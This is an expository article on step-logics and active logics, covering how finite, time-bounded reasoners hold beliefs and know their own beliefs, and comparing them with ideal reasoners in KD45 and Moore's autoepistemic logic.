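# Finite belief sets and self-knowledge in real-time logical reasoners

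## Belief sets, reasoning time and knowledge of one's own beliefs

Researchers in artificial intelligence and logic often model a belief as a sentence that a reasoner holds. The reasoner can be a person, a robot or a program, and the sentence can be in English or a formal language. The sentences a reasoner holds at one moment form its belief set. A physical reasoner has limited memory and speed, so its belief set is finite. But it also needs to know some things about that set, such as whether it already contains an answer to a question. The computer scientists Jennifer Elgot-Drapkin and Donald Perlis addressed this problem in the 1980s with a family of formal systems they first called step-logics, later known as active logics.

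Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis (1990) do not distinguish between belief and knowledge in *Reasoning Situated in Time I*. A reasoner in their sense can "know" a false sentence, because knowing a sentence only means believing it.

### Stored beliefs, implied beliefs and introspection

Suppose a reasoner starts with the sentences A, A → B, and B → C, where → means "implies". A might be "it is raining", B "the street is wet", and C "the street is slippery".

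A sentence is a logical consequence of a set of sentences if it is true in every situation in which all of them are true. B and C are both consequences of the three sentences. So are infinitely many others, most of them useless, such as "A and A", "A and A and A", and "A or D" for any sentence D. At the start, the reasoner has stored none of these. It has three stored beliefs, which are the sentences in its belief set, and infinitely many implied beliefs, which follow from the stored ones but are not in the set.

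A reasoner can take years to learn what follows from its beliefs. Anderson, Gomaa and colleagues (2008) mention the mathematician Andrew Wiles in *Active logic semantics for a single agent in a static world*. Wiles worked for years on a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. He already believed axioms sufficient to guarantee the theorem, but he did not know it was true until he had finished the proof.

A reasoner closes part of the gap by inference. Let it have one rule, modus ponens, which yields Y from X and X → Y. Let it apply the rule once per step to everything that it holds, and let it keep its old beliefs. Its belief set then grows as follows:

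| Step | Belief set |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, A → B, B → C |
| 2 | A, A → B, B → C, B |
| 3 | A, A → B, B → C, B, C |

The reasoner cannot derive C before step 3, because it needs B first. After step 3 it derives nothing new. The sentence A → C also follows from the original three, but modus ponens alone never produces it, so it remains an implied belief however long the reasoner runs. Limited time and the choice of rules can therefore both keep implied beliefs out of the belief set.

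A reasoner is logically omniscient if it believes every logical consequence of its beliefs. If it believes A, A → B and B → C, it also immediately believes B, C, A → C and every other consequence. No reasoner that stores its beliefs one by one in a finite memory can be logically omniscient, since even the single sentence A has infinitely many consequences.

Introspection concerns a reasoner's beliefs about itself. To express them, the reasoner must be able to mention a sentence without asserting it. It does this by quotation, so 'C' is a name for the sentence C. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis write K(i, 'p') for "sentence p is believed at step i", and Now(i) for "the current step is i". Positive introspection is believing that one believes a sentence, when one does. In the example, the reasoner believes A at step 1, and it would show positive introspection by also believing K(1, 'A'). Negative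 introspection is believing that one does not believe a sentence, when one does not. The reasoner does not believe C at step 1, and the corresponding introspective belief is ¬K(1, 'C'), where ¬ means "not".

A reasoner that believes ¬C takes the street not to be slippery, whereas one that believes ¬K(1, 'C') believes that at step 1 it did not believe the street was slippery. ¬K(1, 'C') is true if only stored sentences count as beliefs, but false if implied ones count too, since C followed from the three sentences all along. For a reasoner that works step by step, it is appropriate to count only stored sentences.

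Here, an ideal reasoner is logically omniscient and has complete and correct beliefs about its own beliefs. Logicians have developed detailed formal theories of such reasoners, and these are the natural standard to compare a finite reasoner against.

### The final tray

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis compare the usual logical study of reasoning to examining a tray of theorems. A deductive mechanism proves theorems one after another from axioms and drops each into the tray. The logician looks only at the final contents, asking whether a sentence is in the tray and not whether the reasoner could have proven it within, say, five steps. For the three-sentence example, the tray of classical logic contains B, C, A → C and infinitely many other sentences, and nothing in it shows that B came before C.

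Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis regard ordinary logic as a good tool for describing a reasoner from outside, and they use it for that. They object to treating everything that follows from the reasoner's premises as what it believes while it reasons. In *Active Logics*, Elgot-Drapkin, Kraus and colleagues remark that "prescience" might be a better word than "omniscience" for this idealization, because it gives the reasoner now all the conclusions that a real one might reach in the future.

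The idealization is especially awkward when beliefs conflict, because in classical logic every sentence follows from a contradiction. If the idealized reasoner in the example also came to believe ¬A, its belief set would contain every sentence of the language, which Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call the swamping problem. A reasoner that has taken only a few steps from the same premises has drawn only a few conclusions, so it may still be able to find the contradiction between A and ¬A and respond to it.

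Other researchers had already tried to describe reasoners that are not omniscient. Kurt Konolige allowed a reasoner to have incomplete rules of inference, but assumed that it already believes everything those rules can produce. Given modus ponens alone, such a reasoner would believe B and C immediately and would never believe A → C. Its belief set would be finite in this case, but the account leaves out the interval during which the reasoner believes A and has not yet reached C. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis make the same criticism of the work of Hector Levesque and of Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern, in which the reasoner draws fewer conclusions but still draws them instantaneously.

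### Reasoning while the world changes

This matters mainly because thinking takes time. In *Stop the World---I Want to Think*, Perlis, Elgot-Drapkin and Miller (1991) argue that most formal work treats reasoning as if the world stood still until the reasoner had reached all its conclusions. In their sense, a reasoner works in real time if the world keeps changing while it thinks. At the very least, the time changes. Someone who believes at three o'clock that it is three o'clock must give up that belief a little later, even if nothing else has happened.

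Perlis and his colleagues distinguish reasoning about time from reasoning in time. A historian who works out the order of two battles reasons about time, and how long the historian takes has no bearing on the answer. All reasoning happens in time. Perlis and his colleagues are interested in cases where a reasoner must take account of the time its own reasoning is using up, so they divide time into steps, each roughly as long as one inference takes. For a human, a step would be very short, perhaps a tenth of a second according to the University of Maryland's *Technical Introduction to Active Logic*. Keeping track of the time takes no additional steps, because the reasoner replaces Now(10) with Now(11) in parallel with its other inferences.

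The standard illustration is a scene from melodrama in which Nell is tied to the railroad tracks, a train is approaching, and Dudley must plan and carry out her rescue before it arrives. McDermott (1982), in *A Temporal Logic for Reasoning About Processes and Plans*, used the scene for a different puzzle. Dudley decides to rescue Nell and so comes to believe that she will be safe, which removes the justification for his plan, and he drops it. Without the plan she is in danger again, and the cycle may repeat forever. Dudley's thinking time plays no part in that puzzle, but it became the main point when the Maryland researchers adopted the example. Every second he spends planning leaves one less for the rescue, so searching for the best possible plan may well end in Nell's death.

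In *How to (Plan to) Meet a Deadline Between Now and Then* (1997), Nirkhe, Kraus and colleagues stated the condition simply. If d is the deadline, then at any moment the remaining planning and action must together take no more than d − Now. Suppose that the train will reach Nell at step 100, and that Dudley knows of a rescue that takes 60 steps to carry out. He can think until step 40. At step 41 the same plan would finish too late. Only the value of Now has changed, and without a belief about the current step, Dudley could not tell the difference. Nirkhe and her colleagues implemented variations of the problem in the logic programming language Prolog. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis had designed step-logic with Dudley in mind, but in 1990 they offered no solution.

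Dudley needs to know what he has concluded so far, as well as facts about the train. At step 30 he has to decide whether to go on thinking, and that depends on whether he already has a workable plan. "I have no plan yet" is a negative introspective belief. An omniscient Dudley would not need the word "yet", because he would immediately have any plan his beliefs implied, and further thought alone would never supply one they didn't. The real Dudley may need ten more steps to reach a plan that his present beliefs already imply.

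Confusing what follows from a reasoner's beliefs with what that reasoner has stored can also cause problems when the beliefs are someone else's. Drapkin and Perlis, in *Step-Logics*, describe two reasoners who are asked to check a conclusion that each is able to derive. Each works out that the other can derive it, assumes that the other has therefore already done so, and doesn't derive it itself.

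### From step-logic to active logic

That paper dates from 1986, when Elgot-Drapkin still published as Jennifer Drapkin. She and Perlis proposed studying the steps of reasoning at a given time instead of the collection of all conclusions ever reached. They also insisted on separating two languages. A scientist uses one to describe the reasoner from outside, and can prove in it, for instance, that the reasoner has not reached C by step 2. The reasoner thinks in the other, which may have no words for the reasoner's beliefs. The reasoner in the table above, for example, holds B at step 2 but has no sentence for saying so. A scientist can therefore have a complete theory of a reasoner that has no self-knowledge. For the reasoner to have self-knowledge, its own language must include the expression K(i, 'p').

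Drapkin and Perlis listed eight step-logics, SL0 to SL7, one for each combination of three abilities the reasoner may have: referring to its own beliefs, referring to time, and retracting former beliefs. SL0 has none of these abilities and SL7 has all three. By 1990, only the outside theory of SL0 and the reasoner's own theory in SL7 had been studied in detail.

By March 1994, when the National Science Foundation began to fund a further Maryland project, the investigators were already renaming their formalisms "active logics". Nirkhe's *Time-Situated Reasoning Within Tight Deadlines and Realistic Space and Computation Bounds* (1994) used the new name for a planning system. The name covered a somewhat wider family of formalisms. Nirkhe, Kraus and colleagues attribute the generalization to a limited short-term memory and the introduction of new expressions into the reasoner's language over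 time. The basic idea of a belief set that changes from step to step stayed the same.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis allow only finitely many conclusions at each step, both for the sake of real-time performance and because infinitely many would be implausible in an account of a mind. They add that the number should be small, which their own systems did not yet ensure. A year later, Perlis and his colleagues acknowledged this and called themselves "litterbugs", since a finite set of beliefs can still be enormous. Anderson and colleagues kept the finiteness requirement in 2008, defining the reasoner's knowledge base at each time as a finite set of sentences.

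A reasoner with finitely many beliefs can easily hold ordinary ones about rain and streets, because it can do without most of their consequences. Beliefs about its own beliefs are harder to accommodate. At step 1 the reasoner in the example holds three sentences and lacks infinitely many others, so no finite set could contain a separate true belief about each sentence it lacks. If a reasoner holds only finitely many sentences at each step, what can it know about its own beliefs, and at which step?

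## How an ideal reasoner knows all its own beliefs

An ideal reasoner has infinitely many beliefs, so a theory of it cannot list them all. The usual theory describes them through possible worlds, which are complete ways things could be. For example, a language might have three atomic sentences (sentences that contain no smaller sentences): p for "it is raining", q for "the street is wet" and r for "the shop is open". Each can be true or false, so there are eight possible worlds. A reasoner who believes p and p → q can rule out all but the two worlds in which it is raining and the street is wet. The shop is open in only one of these. According to the theory, the reasoner believes exactly the sentences that are true in both worlds, so it believes q but neither r nor ¬r.

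The philosopher Jaakko Hintikka opened up the modern logic of knowledge and belief with a book in 1962, and logicians usually credit him with this account. David Israel, a contributor to Moore, Croft and colleagues' *Knowledge Representation and Natural-Language Semantics* (1985), points out that Hintikka's original version worked with rules for manipulating sentences, and that he adopted possible worlds later. Reichgelt (1989), in *Logics for reasoning about knowledge and belief*, sets out the form that became standard. It has a set of worlds, one of which is the actual world, and a relation of accessibility between worlds. A world v is accessible from a world w if, for all that the reasoner believes in w, v could be the real one. Writing Lp for "the reasoner believes p", the rule is:

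Lp is true in w if and only if p is true in every world accessible from w.

Logical omniscience follows directly. If p and p → q are true in every accessible world, then so is q, because no world makes the first two true and q false. The length of the proof makes no difference. On this model, Wiles would have believed Fermat's Last Theorem as soon as he accepted the axioms, since the theorem holds in every world where the axioms hold. The reasoner also believes every tautology, such as "r or not r", because tautologies are true in all worlds.

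No world makes both p and ¬p true, so a reasoner with contradictory beliefs has no accessible worlds. Every sentence is then trivially true in all of them, and the swamping problem returns. The account also cannot distinguish sentences that are true in the same worlds. Reichgelt's example is "it is raining outside" and "arithmetic is incomplete and it is raining outside". The second adds only a mathematical truth, so anyone who believes the first must believe the second, even if they have never heard of incompleteness. Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026), in *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, raise the same objection with a case adapted from Robert Stalnaker, in which William III of England has views about avoiding war with France but no concept of nuclear war.

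### Introspection and the system KD45

The rule for L also applies to sentences that already contain L. LLp, "the reasoner believes that it believes p", is true in w if Lp is true in every world accessible from w. Whether Lp is true in those worlds depends on which worlds are accessible from them, so the pattern of accessibility determines how much the reasoner knows about its own beliefs.

A transitive accessibility relation guarantees positive introspection. The relation is transitive if the reasoner can reach in one move any world it can reach in two. If Lp is true in w, then p is true in every world one move away, and therefore in every world two moves away. So Lp is true in every world accessible from w, which means LLp is true in w.

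Negative introspection instead needs the accessibility relation to be euclidean, meaning that all the worlds accessible from any world w are accessible from one another. If Lp is false in w, then p is false in some world u accessible from w. Since u is also accessible from every world accessible from w, Lp is false in all of them, and the reasoner believes ¬Lp.

Together with a condition that keeps beliefs consistent, these make up the system KD45, which Reichgelt describes as the consensus choice for belief:

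| Condition on accessibility | Sentence that always holds | Label |
|---|---|---|
| None | L(p → q) → (Lp → Lq) | K |
| Serial: every world has access to at least one world | Lp → ¬L¬p | D |
| Transitive | Lp → LLp | 4 |
| Euclidean | ¬Lp → L¬Lp | 5 |

In the stricter sense of knowledge, a reasoner knows only truths. Logicians model this by replacing the serial condition with the stronger condition that every world is accessible from itself, which gives the system S5.

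In KD45, the worlds accessible from the actual one all have access to each other and to nothing else. A single nonempty set of worlds therefore captures everything the reasoner believes, including what it believes about itself. In the example, q is true in both worlds and r in only one, so Lq and ¬Lr are true in both. The reasoner believes both that it believes the street is wet and that it does not believe the shop is open.

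Israel thought this was too much introspection to assume. He kept logical omniscience, mainly for technical convenience, but proposed replacing 4 and 5 with a weaker principle, Lp → ¬L¬Lp, under which a reasoner who believes p does not believe that it doesn't believe p. He was motivated by how odd it is to assert "it is raining, but I don't believe that it is raining". An ideal reasoner in this sense avoids a certain kind of mistake about itself, but it can still have no opinion about many of its own beliefs.

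### Moore's autoepistemic logic

KD45 describes how an ideal reasoner's beliefs relate to one another, but it does not determine which beliefs the reasoner should have given certain premises. If a reasoner believes p, KD45 does not imply that it doesn't believe r, because it might believe both. Deriving ¬Lr (the reasoner does not believe r) requires the further assumption that the reasoner has no basis for its beliefs other than the premises.

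Robert Moore, a computer scientist at SRI International, built this assumption into a logic he called autoepistemic, from the Greek for self and knowledge. *Semantical Considerations On Nonmonotonic Logic* (Moore, 1985) presents it as a model of an ideally rational agent reasoning about its own beliefs. Moore's example was his belief that he had no older brother. Nobody had told him this, but he believed that he would know if he had an older brother, and he knew of none.

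Such reasoning is nonmonotonic, meaning that a new premise can remove an old conclusion. If Moore learned of an older brother, he could no longer conclude that he had none. In the 1983 version of the paper, which Moore and colleagues reprint, he contrasts this with guessing that a particular bird can fly because most birds can. That guess may be wrong even when its premises are true. The conclusion about the brother must be true if its premises are. But one of those premises is "I do not believe that I have an older brother", and its truth depends on the speaker's whole set of beliefs. Moore compares this premise to "I am hungry", which can be true at one time and false at another.

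Let A now stand for a whole set of premises, and T for the complete set of beliefs that an ideal reasoner might base on them. Let Cn(X) be the set of all logical consequences of X. Moore's condition is:

T = Cn(A ∪ {Lx : x ∈ T} ∪ {¬Lx : x ∉ T})

In words, T must contain exactly what follows from the premises together with "I believe x" for every x in T and "I do not believe x" for every x outside T. Moore calls such a set T a stable expansion of A. Cn is ordinary propositional logic, which treats Lx as an atomic sentence, so all the self-knowledge comes from the two added collections of sentences. Because L applies to a sentence and not to a quoted name of one, no sentence in the language can refer to itself, which avoids the paradoxes of self-reference.

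Both collections are necessary. In 1980, Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle published a similar logic whose condition included only the second. As Moore observed, their reasoners knew everything about what they did not believe but might know nothing about what they did believe.

Suppose that the only premise is p, "it is raining", and that q, "the street is wet", is the only other atomic sentence. Without p → q, nothing connects the two. The first members of T are these:

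| Members of T | Reason |
|---|---|
| p | It is the premise |
| p ∧ p, p ∨ q | They follow from p |
| Lp, L(p ∨ q) | p and p ∨ q are in T |
| ¬Lq, ¬L¬q, ¬L¬p | q, ¬q and ¬p are outside T |
| LLp, L¬Lq | Lp and ¬Lq are in T |
| ¬LLq | Lq is outside T |

T also contains Lx → x for every sentence x. This conditional follows from x if x is in T, and from ¬Lx if x is not in T. An ideal reasoner thus believes of each of its beliefs that it is true. Israel objected to a principle of this kind, arguing that it is irrational for people to believe that they are in no way mistaken. Philosophers call this difficulty the paradox of the preface, after an author who stands by every statement in a book but admits in the preface that some are surely wrong.

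### A definition without a procedure

Because T appears on both sides of Moore's condition, one can use the condition to test a candidate for T, but not to derive T from A. The test is to form the set on the right using the candidate and check whether the result is the same set. A candidate that passes is called a fixed point of this operation, because the operation returns it unchanged.

Starting with the consequences of p and repeatedly applying the equation's right-hand side does not produce T in any finite number of rounds. The starting set contains p but not Lp, since "I believe that it is raining" does not follow from "it is raining" in ordinary logic. The first round therefore adds both Lp and ¬LLp, so the reasoner believes that it believes p and also believes that it has no such belief about itself. The second round replaces ¬LLp with LLp but adds ¬LLLp, because LLp was not in the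 previous set. Each later round likewise corrects the error at one level and repeats it at the next.

Moore explains that in ordinary logic, a sentence derived at one stage stays derived at all later stages, and the theorems are all the sentences derived at some stage. A conclusion drawn from the absence of a sentence may have to be withdrawn, because the missing sentence may be derived later.

For some premises there is no T. One example is the premise ¬Lp → p, "if I do not believe that it is raining, then it is raining". If p is outside T, then ¬Lp is in T, and p follows, so p must be in T. But if p is in T, then Lp is in T, and the premise no longer supports p. Repeating the operation therefore alternates forever between a set with p and one without it. Even the premise Lp alone has no stable expansion, because it makes the reasoner believe that it believes p but gives it no ground for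 p.

Some sets of premises have two stable expansions. If the premises are ¬Lp → q and ¬Lq → p, a reasoner who does not believe p concludes q, and one who does not believe q concludes p. One expansion therefore contains p without q, and the other contains q without p. The premises give no reason to prefer either. Moore accepted that an ideal reasoner could end up with either set. He suggested that an outside observer who knew only the premises should attribute to the reasoner only the sentences in both sets.

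The premise Lp → p also has two stable expansions. In one, the reasoner does not believe p, and the premise gives it no reason to. In the other, it believes p, so Lp holds and p follows from the premise. This second expansion is hard to defend because the reasoner's only reason for believing p is that it already believes p. A stricter definition in the lecture slides *Autoepistemic logic (AEL)* (2002) rules it out. The reasoner may start only from the premises and from its lack of certain beliefs, so it cannot use Lp as a reason for p.

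### Describing an infinite belief set in a finite way

T is infinite whenever it exists, but it may still have a short description. A sentence is objective if it does not contain L. Moore proved that two stable sets with the same objective sentences are identical, so the reasoner's beliefs about the world determine all its beliefs about its own beliefs. The proof is by induction on how deeply L is nested. For an objective sentence x, T contains Lx if x is in T and ¬Lx if it is not. This determines whether T contains any given sentence in which L applies only to objective sentences, because such sentences are built from objective parts and parts of the form Lx. The same argument then applies to each deeper level of nesting.

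Possible worlds make the description finite. Moore (1984) turned to them in *Possible-World Semantics For Autoepistemic Logic* because it was difficult to prove from his original definition that stable expansions existed. The sentences true in every world of a set form a stable set if Lx counts as true whenever x is true in all of those worlds. For the premise p, two worlds are enough: one where it is raining and the street is wet, and one where it is raining and the street is dry. This method let Moore prove that ¬Lp → q and ¬Lq → p have two stable expansions, which he had earlier only made plausible.

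A language with two atomic sentences has four worlds, which form fifteen nonempty sets. The language therefore has only fifteen consistent stable sets, although each is infinite. A language with n atomic sentences has 2ⁿ worlds, so listing them soon becomes impractical as n grows, but the list is always finite.

A finite machine could therefore store a description of T and compute answers to questions about T from it. But if only stored sentences count as beliefs, T would not be the machine's belief set. The two worlds determine that LLLLp is in T, but the machine would still have to compute this.

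### The cost of finding the ideal beliefs

Working it out can take a great deal of computation. In *The Complexity of Reasoning for Fragments of Autoepistemic Logic*, Creignou, Meier and colleagues (2011) study three questions about a finite set of premises: whether it has a stable expansion, whether a given sentence belongs to at least one, and whether it belongs to all of them. They rely on Ilkka Niemelä's result that deciding which belief sentences in the premises are true is enough to identify a stable expansion.

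Their example concerns a car, and has four premises. The vehicle is a car. If it is a three-wheeler, it is a rickshaw. If it is a car and the reasoner does not believe it is a three-wheeler, it is a four-wheeler. If the reasoner believes it is a rickshaw, it is a three-wheeler. Two belief sentences occur here, which gives four combinations to test:

| Believes "three-wheeler"? | Believes "rickshaw"? | Do these follow? | Result |
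|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | Neither follows | Stable expansion, with "four-wheeler" |
| No | Yes | Both follow | Fails |
| Yes | No | Neither follows | Fails |
| Yes | Yes | Both follow | Stable expansion |

A combination passes if the sentences that follow from it are exactly those the reasoner is supposed to believe. The last row passes only because the belief that the car is a rickshaw supports itself.

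Twenty belief sentences would give 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. To test each one, the reasoner has to decide whether certain sentences follow from others, which is itself a hard problem. In many famous hard problems, by contrast, such as whether some assignment of truth values makes a formula true, a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that the three questions are complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which places them above the ordinary problems of propositional logic unless the hierarchy collapses.

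Creignou and colleagues looked for simpler languages in which the questions become easy. Removing negation while keeping "and" and "or" does not help, because the belief operator can simulate negation. The difficulty drops by one level if "or" is the only connective, and it disappears for practical purposes if "and" is the only one, but both languages can express very little.

In first-order logic, which adds "all" and "some", the three questions are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can answer them correctly in every case. To include ¬Lx in T, a reasoner must establish that x does not follow from what it believes, and first-order logic has no general method for this. Beliefs about what one does not believe are therefore a large part of why the ideal is unattainable.

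### What the ideal is for

Moore did not think any finite reasoner could match T. He called his logic a competence model, which assumes unlimited time and memory. He thought a rational reasoner's behavior ought to come closer to the model as its time and memory increased. Reichgelt reports that many logicians respond similarly to the problem of logical omniscience, saying that they study ideal rational agents and that the limits of actual agents are irrelevant.

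Hector Levesque made the defense more precise by using possible worlds only for implicit belief, meaning whatever would be true if the world were as the reasoner takes it to be. He gave a separate account of the beliefs a reasoner actively holds. On this reading, T records what a reasoner is committed to. Somebody who accepts p and p → q is committed to q even if they have never considered q. If they later deny q, others can fairly tell them that they must give something up. Such a theory needs no assumptions about the reasoner's speed or memory.

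But the ideal-reasoner model is less useful for predicting what a reasoner will do. Reichgelt notes that artificial systems are necessarily limited, and that a logic that ignores their limits will support false conclusions about these systems.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis illustrate their objection to omniscience with the puzzle of the three wise men, in which each man must infer that he has a white spot from the behavior of the others, especially from how much time has passed. If the men are omniscient, nobody needs time to think, and much of the sense of the puzzle is lost. Autoepistemic logic has the same limitation. Because Lp does not refer to a step, the logic cannot distinguish not believing p yet from never coming to believe it.

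They also deny that a reasoner in a changing world generally has a final set of conclusions. This undermines Moore's suggestion that a reasoner with more time should come closer to T. His suggestion seems to hold only while the premises stay fixed.

Even with fixed premises, a finite reasoner's accurate beliefs about itself can fall outside the ideal set. Everything it correctly infers about rain and streets is in that set, so on those subjects it has at worst a part of what the ideal reasoner has. But at step 1 of the three-sentence example, the finite reasoner would be right to say that it does not believe the street is slippery. An ideal reasoner with the same premises believes that it believes the street is slippery, so the finite reasoner's accurate report is not in the ideal set.

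## How a step-by-step reasoner keeps its belief set finite

A reasoner can accurately report "at step 1 I did not believe that the street was slippery" only if there is a definite set of sentences that it believes at step 1. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis define the belief set at each step directly, as the output of a function that takes the reasoner's past as its input. Defining it by a set of possible worlds would not work, because such a set determines infinitely many beliefs at once.

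### The definition of a step-logic

A step-logic consists of a formal language and two functions. The observation function, OBS, gives the set of sentences that the reasoner takes in from outside at each step. For example, OBS(3) is the set of observations at step 3. Each set may be empty but must be finite. Observations include the reasoner's premises as well as anything it perceives later, because every reasoner starts at step 0 with no beliefs.

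A history is a finite record of a course of reasoning. Each entry pairs a finite set of beliefs with a finite set of observations. The inference function, INF, takes a history and returns the next belief set, which must also be finite. INF is defined for every conceivable history, including those that never occur, so it also determines how the reasoner would respond to other observations.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis call the sentences that a reasoner believes at step i its i-theorems. Writing Thm(i) for the set of i-theorems, the definition is:

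Thm(0) = ∅

Thm(i) = INF(⟨Thm(0), OBS(1)⟩, ⟨Thm(1), OBS(2)⟩, …, ⟨Thm(i − 1), OBS(i)⟩) for i > 0

The reasoner starts with no beliefs, and its beliefs at step i depend on all its earlier beliefs and everything it has observed up to and including step i.

Suppose a reasoner observes at step 1 that all birds fly, and at step 3 that Tweety is a bird. Its inference function keeps all old beliefs, adds new observations, and applies general statements to individuals. The history of the first five steps is then:

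| Entry | Beliefs at the previous step | New observations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | All birds fly |
| 2 | All birds fly | None |
| 3 | All birds fly | Tweety is a bird |
| 4 | All birds fly, Tweety is a bird | None |
| 5 | All birds fly, Tweety is a bird, Tweety flies | None |

The reasoner believes that Tweety is a bird at step 3, when it makes the observation, and that Tweety flies at step 4.

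Every belief set is finite, by induction on the step number. Thm(0) is empty. Suppose all the belief sets before step i are finite. The observation sets are finite too, so the pairs up to this point form a history. INF returns a finite set for any history, so Thm(i) is finite.

The proof is easy because the definition of INF already requires finite values. The harder task is choosing inference rules that satisfy this definition. Modus ponens satisfies it because n sentences form at most n² ordered pairs, and each pair gives at most one conclusion. The rule "from A, infer A or D, for any sentence D" would violate it by producing infinitely many conclusions from one belief in a single step. Classical logic allows this rule, but a step-logic could use it only with some restriction on D.

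Even if every belief set is finite, a reasoner may hold infinitely many beliefs over time. Goldberg and Perlis, in *Real-Time Metacognition and Applications*, run an example like the one about the wet street, with a clock and an extra premise, B → D, where D might be "the traffic is slow".

| Step | Belief set | New conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Now(1), A, A → B, B → C, B → D | None |
| 2 | Now(2), A, A → B, B → C, B → D, B | B |
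| 3 | Now(3), A, A → B, B → C, B → D, B, C, D | C and D |

The reasoner derives C and D at the same step because a step-logic is deterministic: at each step, the reasoner draws every conclusion that its rules allow from the step before. After step 3, only its belief about the time changes. It then always has eight beliefs, but by step n it has held n + 7 different sentences. If it runs forever, it will hold infinitely many different beliefs over time, but never more than eight at once.

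### SL0, a reasoner that derives only tautologies

The usual axiom systems for propositional logic have infinitely many axioms, so a reasoner that believed all of them would have an infinite belief set before it drew any conclusions.

Drapkin and Perlis, in *A Preliminary Excursion into Step-Logics*, show how to avoid this in SL0, the simplest of their eight step-logics. Its reasoner has the atomic sentences P0, P1, P2 and so on, the connectives ¬ and →, and modus ponens as its only rule. Its axioms take three forms:

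- β → (γ → β)
- (β → (γ → δ)) → ((β → γ) → (β → δ))
- (¬γ → ¬β) → ((¬γ → β) → γ)

The Greek letters stand for any sentences, so each form has infinitely many instances. The reasoner receives them gradually. An instance becomes available at step i if it has at most i connectives and all the numbers on its atomic sentences are below i. (In the 1990 version, the number of connectives must also be below i, which delays some axioms by one step.)

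Only finitely many sentences meet both limits at a given step, and every instance meets them eventually. Both limits are needed. Without the limit on atomic sentences, the reasoner would add P0 → (P0 → P0), P1 → (P1 → P1), P2 → (P2 → P2) and so on without end at step 2. If length were unlimited, it would add infinitely many sentences built from P0 alone, because they could be of any length.

The shortest axioms have two connectives, so the reasoner believes nothing until step 2. It then has four beliefs:

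- P0 → (P0 → P0)
- P0 → (P1 → P0)
- P1 → (P0 → P1)
- P1 → (P1 → P1)

Counting the available instances gives 45 beliefs at step 3 and 896 at step 4. None of these is the tautology P0 → P0. The standard proof of that sentence uses an axiom with eight connectives, which becomes available only at step 8, and then applies modus ponens twice. The reasoner therefore comes to believe P0 → P0 at step 10, when it already has an enormous number of other beliefs.

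By the Boundedness Lemma, the reasoner's belief set is still finite. For every step i from 2 onward, there is a finite list of sentences such that an observer can prove that the reasoner believes a sentence at step i if and only if it is on the list. The limits on axioms also apply to conclusions, because modus ponens only yields the right-hand part of an implication that the reasoner already holds. That part is shorter than the implication and contains no new atomic sentences.

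Drapkin and Perlis use this lemma to prove that SL0 is analytically complete. For every sentence α and every step i, an observer can prove either that the reasoner believes α at step i or that it does not. The difficult part is proving that it does not, because failing to find a derivation does not prove that none exists. Since the list of beliefs is finite, the observer can instead compare α with every sentence on it. At step 2, for example, the observer need only compare P0 → P0 with four sentences. SL0 includes axioms that specify when two sentences are different, so the observer can prove that P0 → P0 is not one of the four.

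Analytic completeness concerns what the reasoner believes at a particular step, not whether it will ever believe a given sentence. For SL0, an observer could also determine whether the reasoner will ever believe a sentence, by using truth tables to check whether it is a tautology. For a reasoner with full first-order logic, no algorithm could determine this for every sentence. Drapkin and Perlis are not troubled by this, because they want to know what a reasoner can establish in ten seconds or ten years.

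An observer often needs to know what someone has not concluded by a certain time. In Drapkin and Perlis's version of the puzzle of the three wise men, the men sit one behind another, and each can see only the cards behind the chairs in front of him. The cards come from a set of three white and two black. After 29 minutes of silence, the man at the front, who can see no cards, announces that his is white. If his card and the middle man's had both been black, the man at the back would have known at once that his own was white. Because the man at the back stayed silent, the middle man could infer that the two cards were not both black, so if he had seen a black card in front of him, he would have known that his own was white and said so. The man at the front therefore relies on two facts about what the other two have not concluded despite having had enough time. SL0 cannot solve the puzzle,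 but it gives an observer facts of this kind about one very simple reasoner.

Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis did not consider SL0 a suitable model of commonsense reasoning. Its language is too weak, and it produces far too many tautologies. When they ran it in Prolog on an IBM PC-AT, the accumulated theorems severely slowed the computation at a very early step.

### The rules of SL7

SL7 has a first-order language with the expressions Now and K, and with a third, Contra, for contradictions. Its reasoner generally receives no logical axioms. It starts from whatever premises a designer supplies as observations, and its inference function applies these rules to the most recent step:

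| Rule | Condition | Belief at step i + 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clock | None | Now(i + 1) |
| Observation | α is in OBS(i + 1) | α |
| Modus ponens | α and α → β are beliefs at step i | β |
| Modus ponens for general statements | The beliefs at step i include "everything that is P is Q" and "a is P" | "a is Q" |
| Direct contradiction | α and ¬α are beliefs at step i | Contra(i, 'α', '¬α') |
| Inheritance | α is a belief at step i, with two exceptions | α |

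There is also a rule of negative introspection, which gives the reasoner beliefs about what it did not believe one step earlier.

The reasoner keeps a belief at the next step only if it inherits or rederives that belief, so SL7 needs no rule for deleting beliefs. The reasoner does not inherit its belief about the current time, which the clock rule updates, or any sentence involved in a contradiction it has noted. If Contra(i − 1, 'α', '¬α') is in the belief set at step i, the reasoner inherits neither α nor ¬α at step i + 1.

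Contra sentences, like K sentences, include a step number. A belief that there was a contradiction at step 5 is still true at step 50, so the reasoner can safely inherit it. Elgot-Drapkin and Perlis considered adding a step number to every belief, but that would have complicated carrying ordinary beliefs forward as continuing truths.

The inheritance rule keeps ordinary beliefs about a changing world for too long. Anderson and colleagues point out that someone who sees rain may reasonably believe a moment later that it is still raining, but that one observation does not justify believing it indefinitely. The SL7 reasoner would keep believing it until it derived or observed the opposite.

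### What a contradiction does

Suppose that the reasoner starts with A ("it is raining") and A → B ("if it is raining, the street is wet"). At step 2 it looks outside and observes ¬B. Leaving out the clock and the introspective beliefs, its belief sets are as follows:

| Step | Belief set |
|---|---|
| 1 | A, A → B |
| 2 | A, A → B, B, ¬B |
| 3 | A, A → B, B, ¬B, Contra(2, 'B', '¬B') |
| 4 | A, A → B, B, Contra(2, 'B', '¬B'), Contra(3, 'B', '¬B') |

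The contradiction arises at step 2, and the reasoner notes it at step 3. It still holds both B and ¬B at step 3, because it stops inheriting them only after it has noted the contradiction. At step 4 it inherits neither. B returns immediately through modus ponens, because A and A → B are still in the belief set, but ¬B came from a single observation and does not return.

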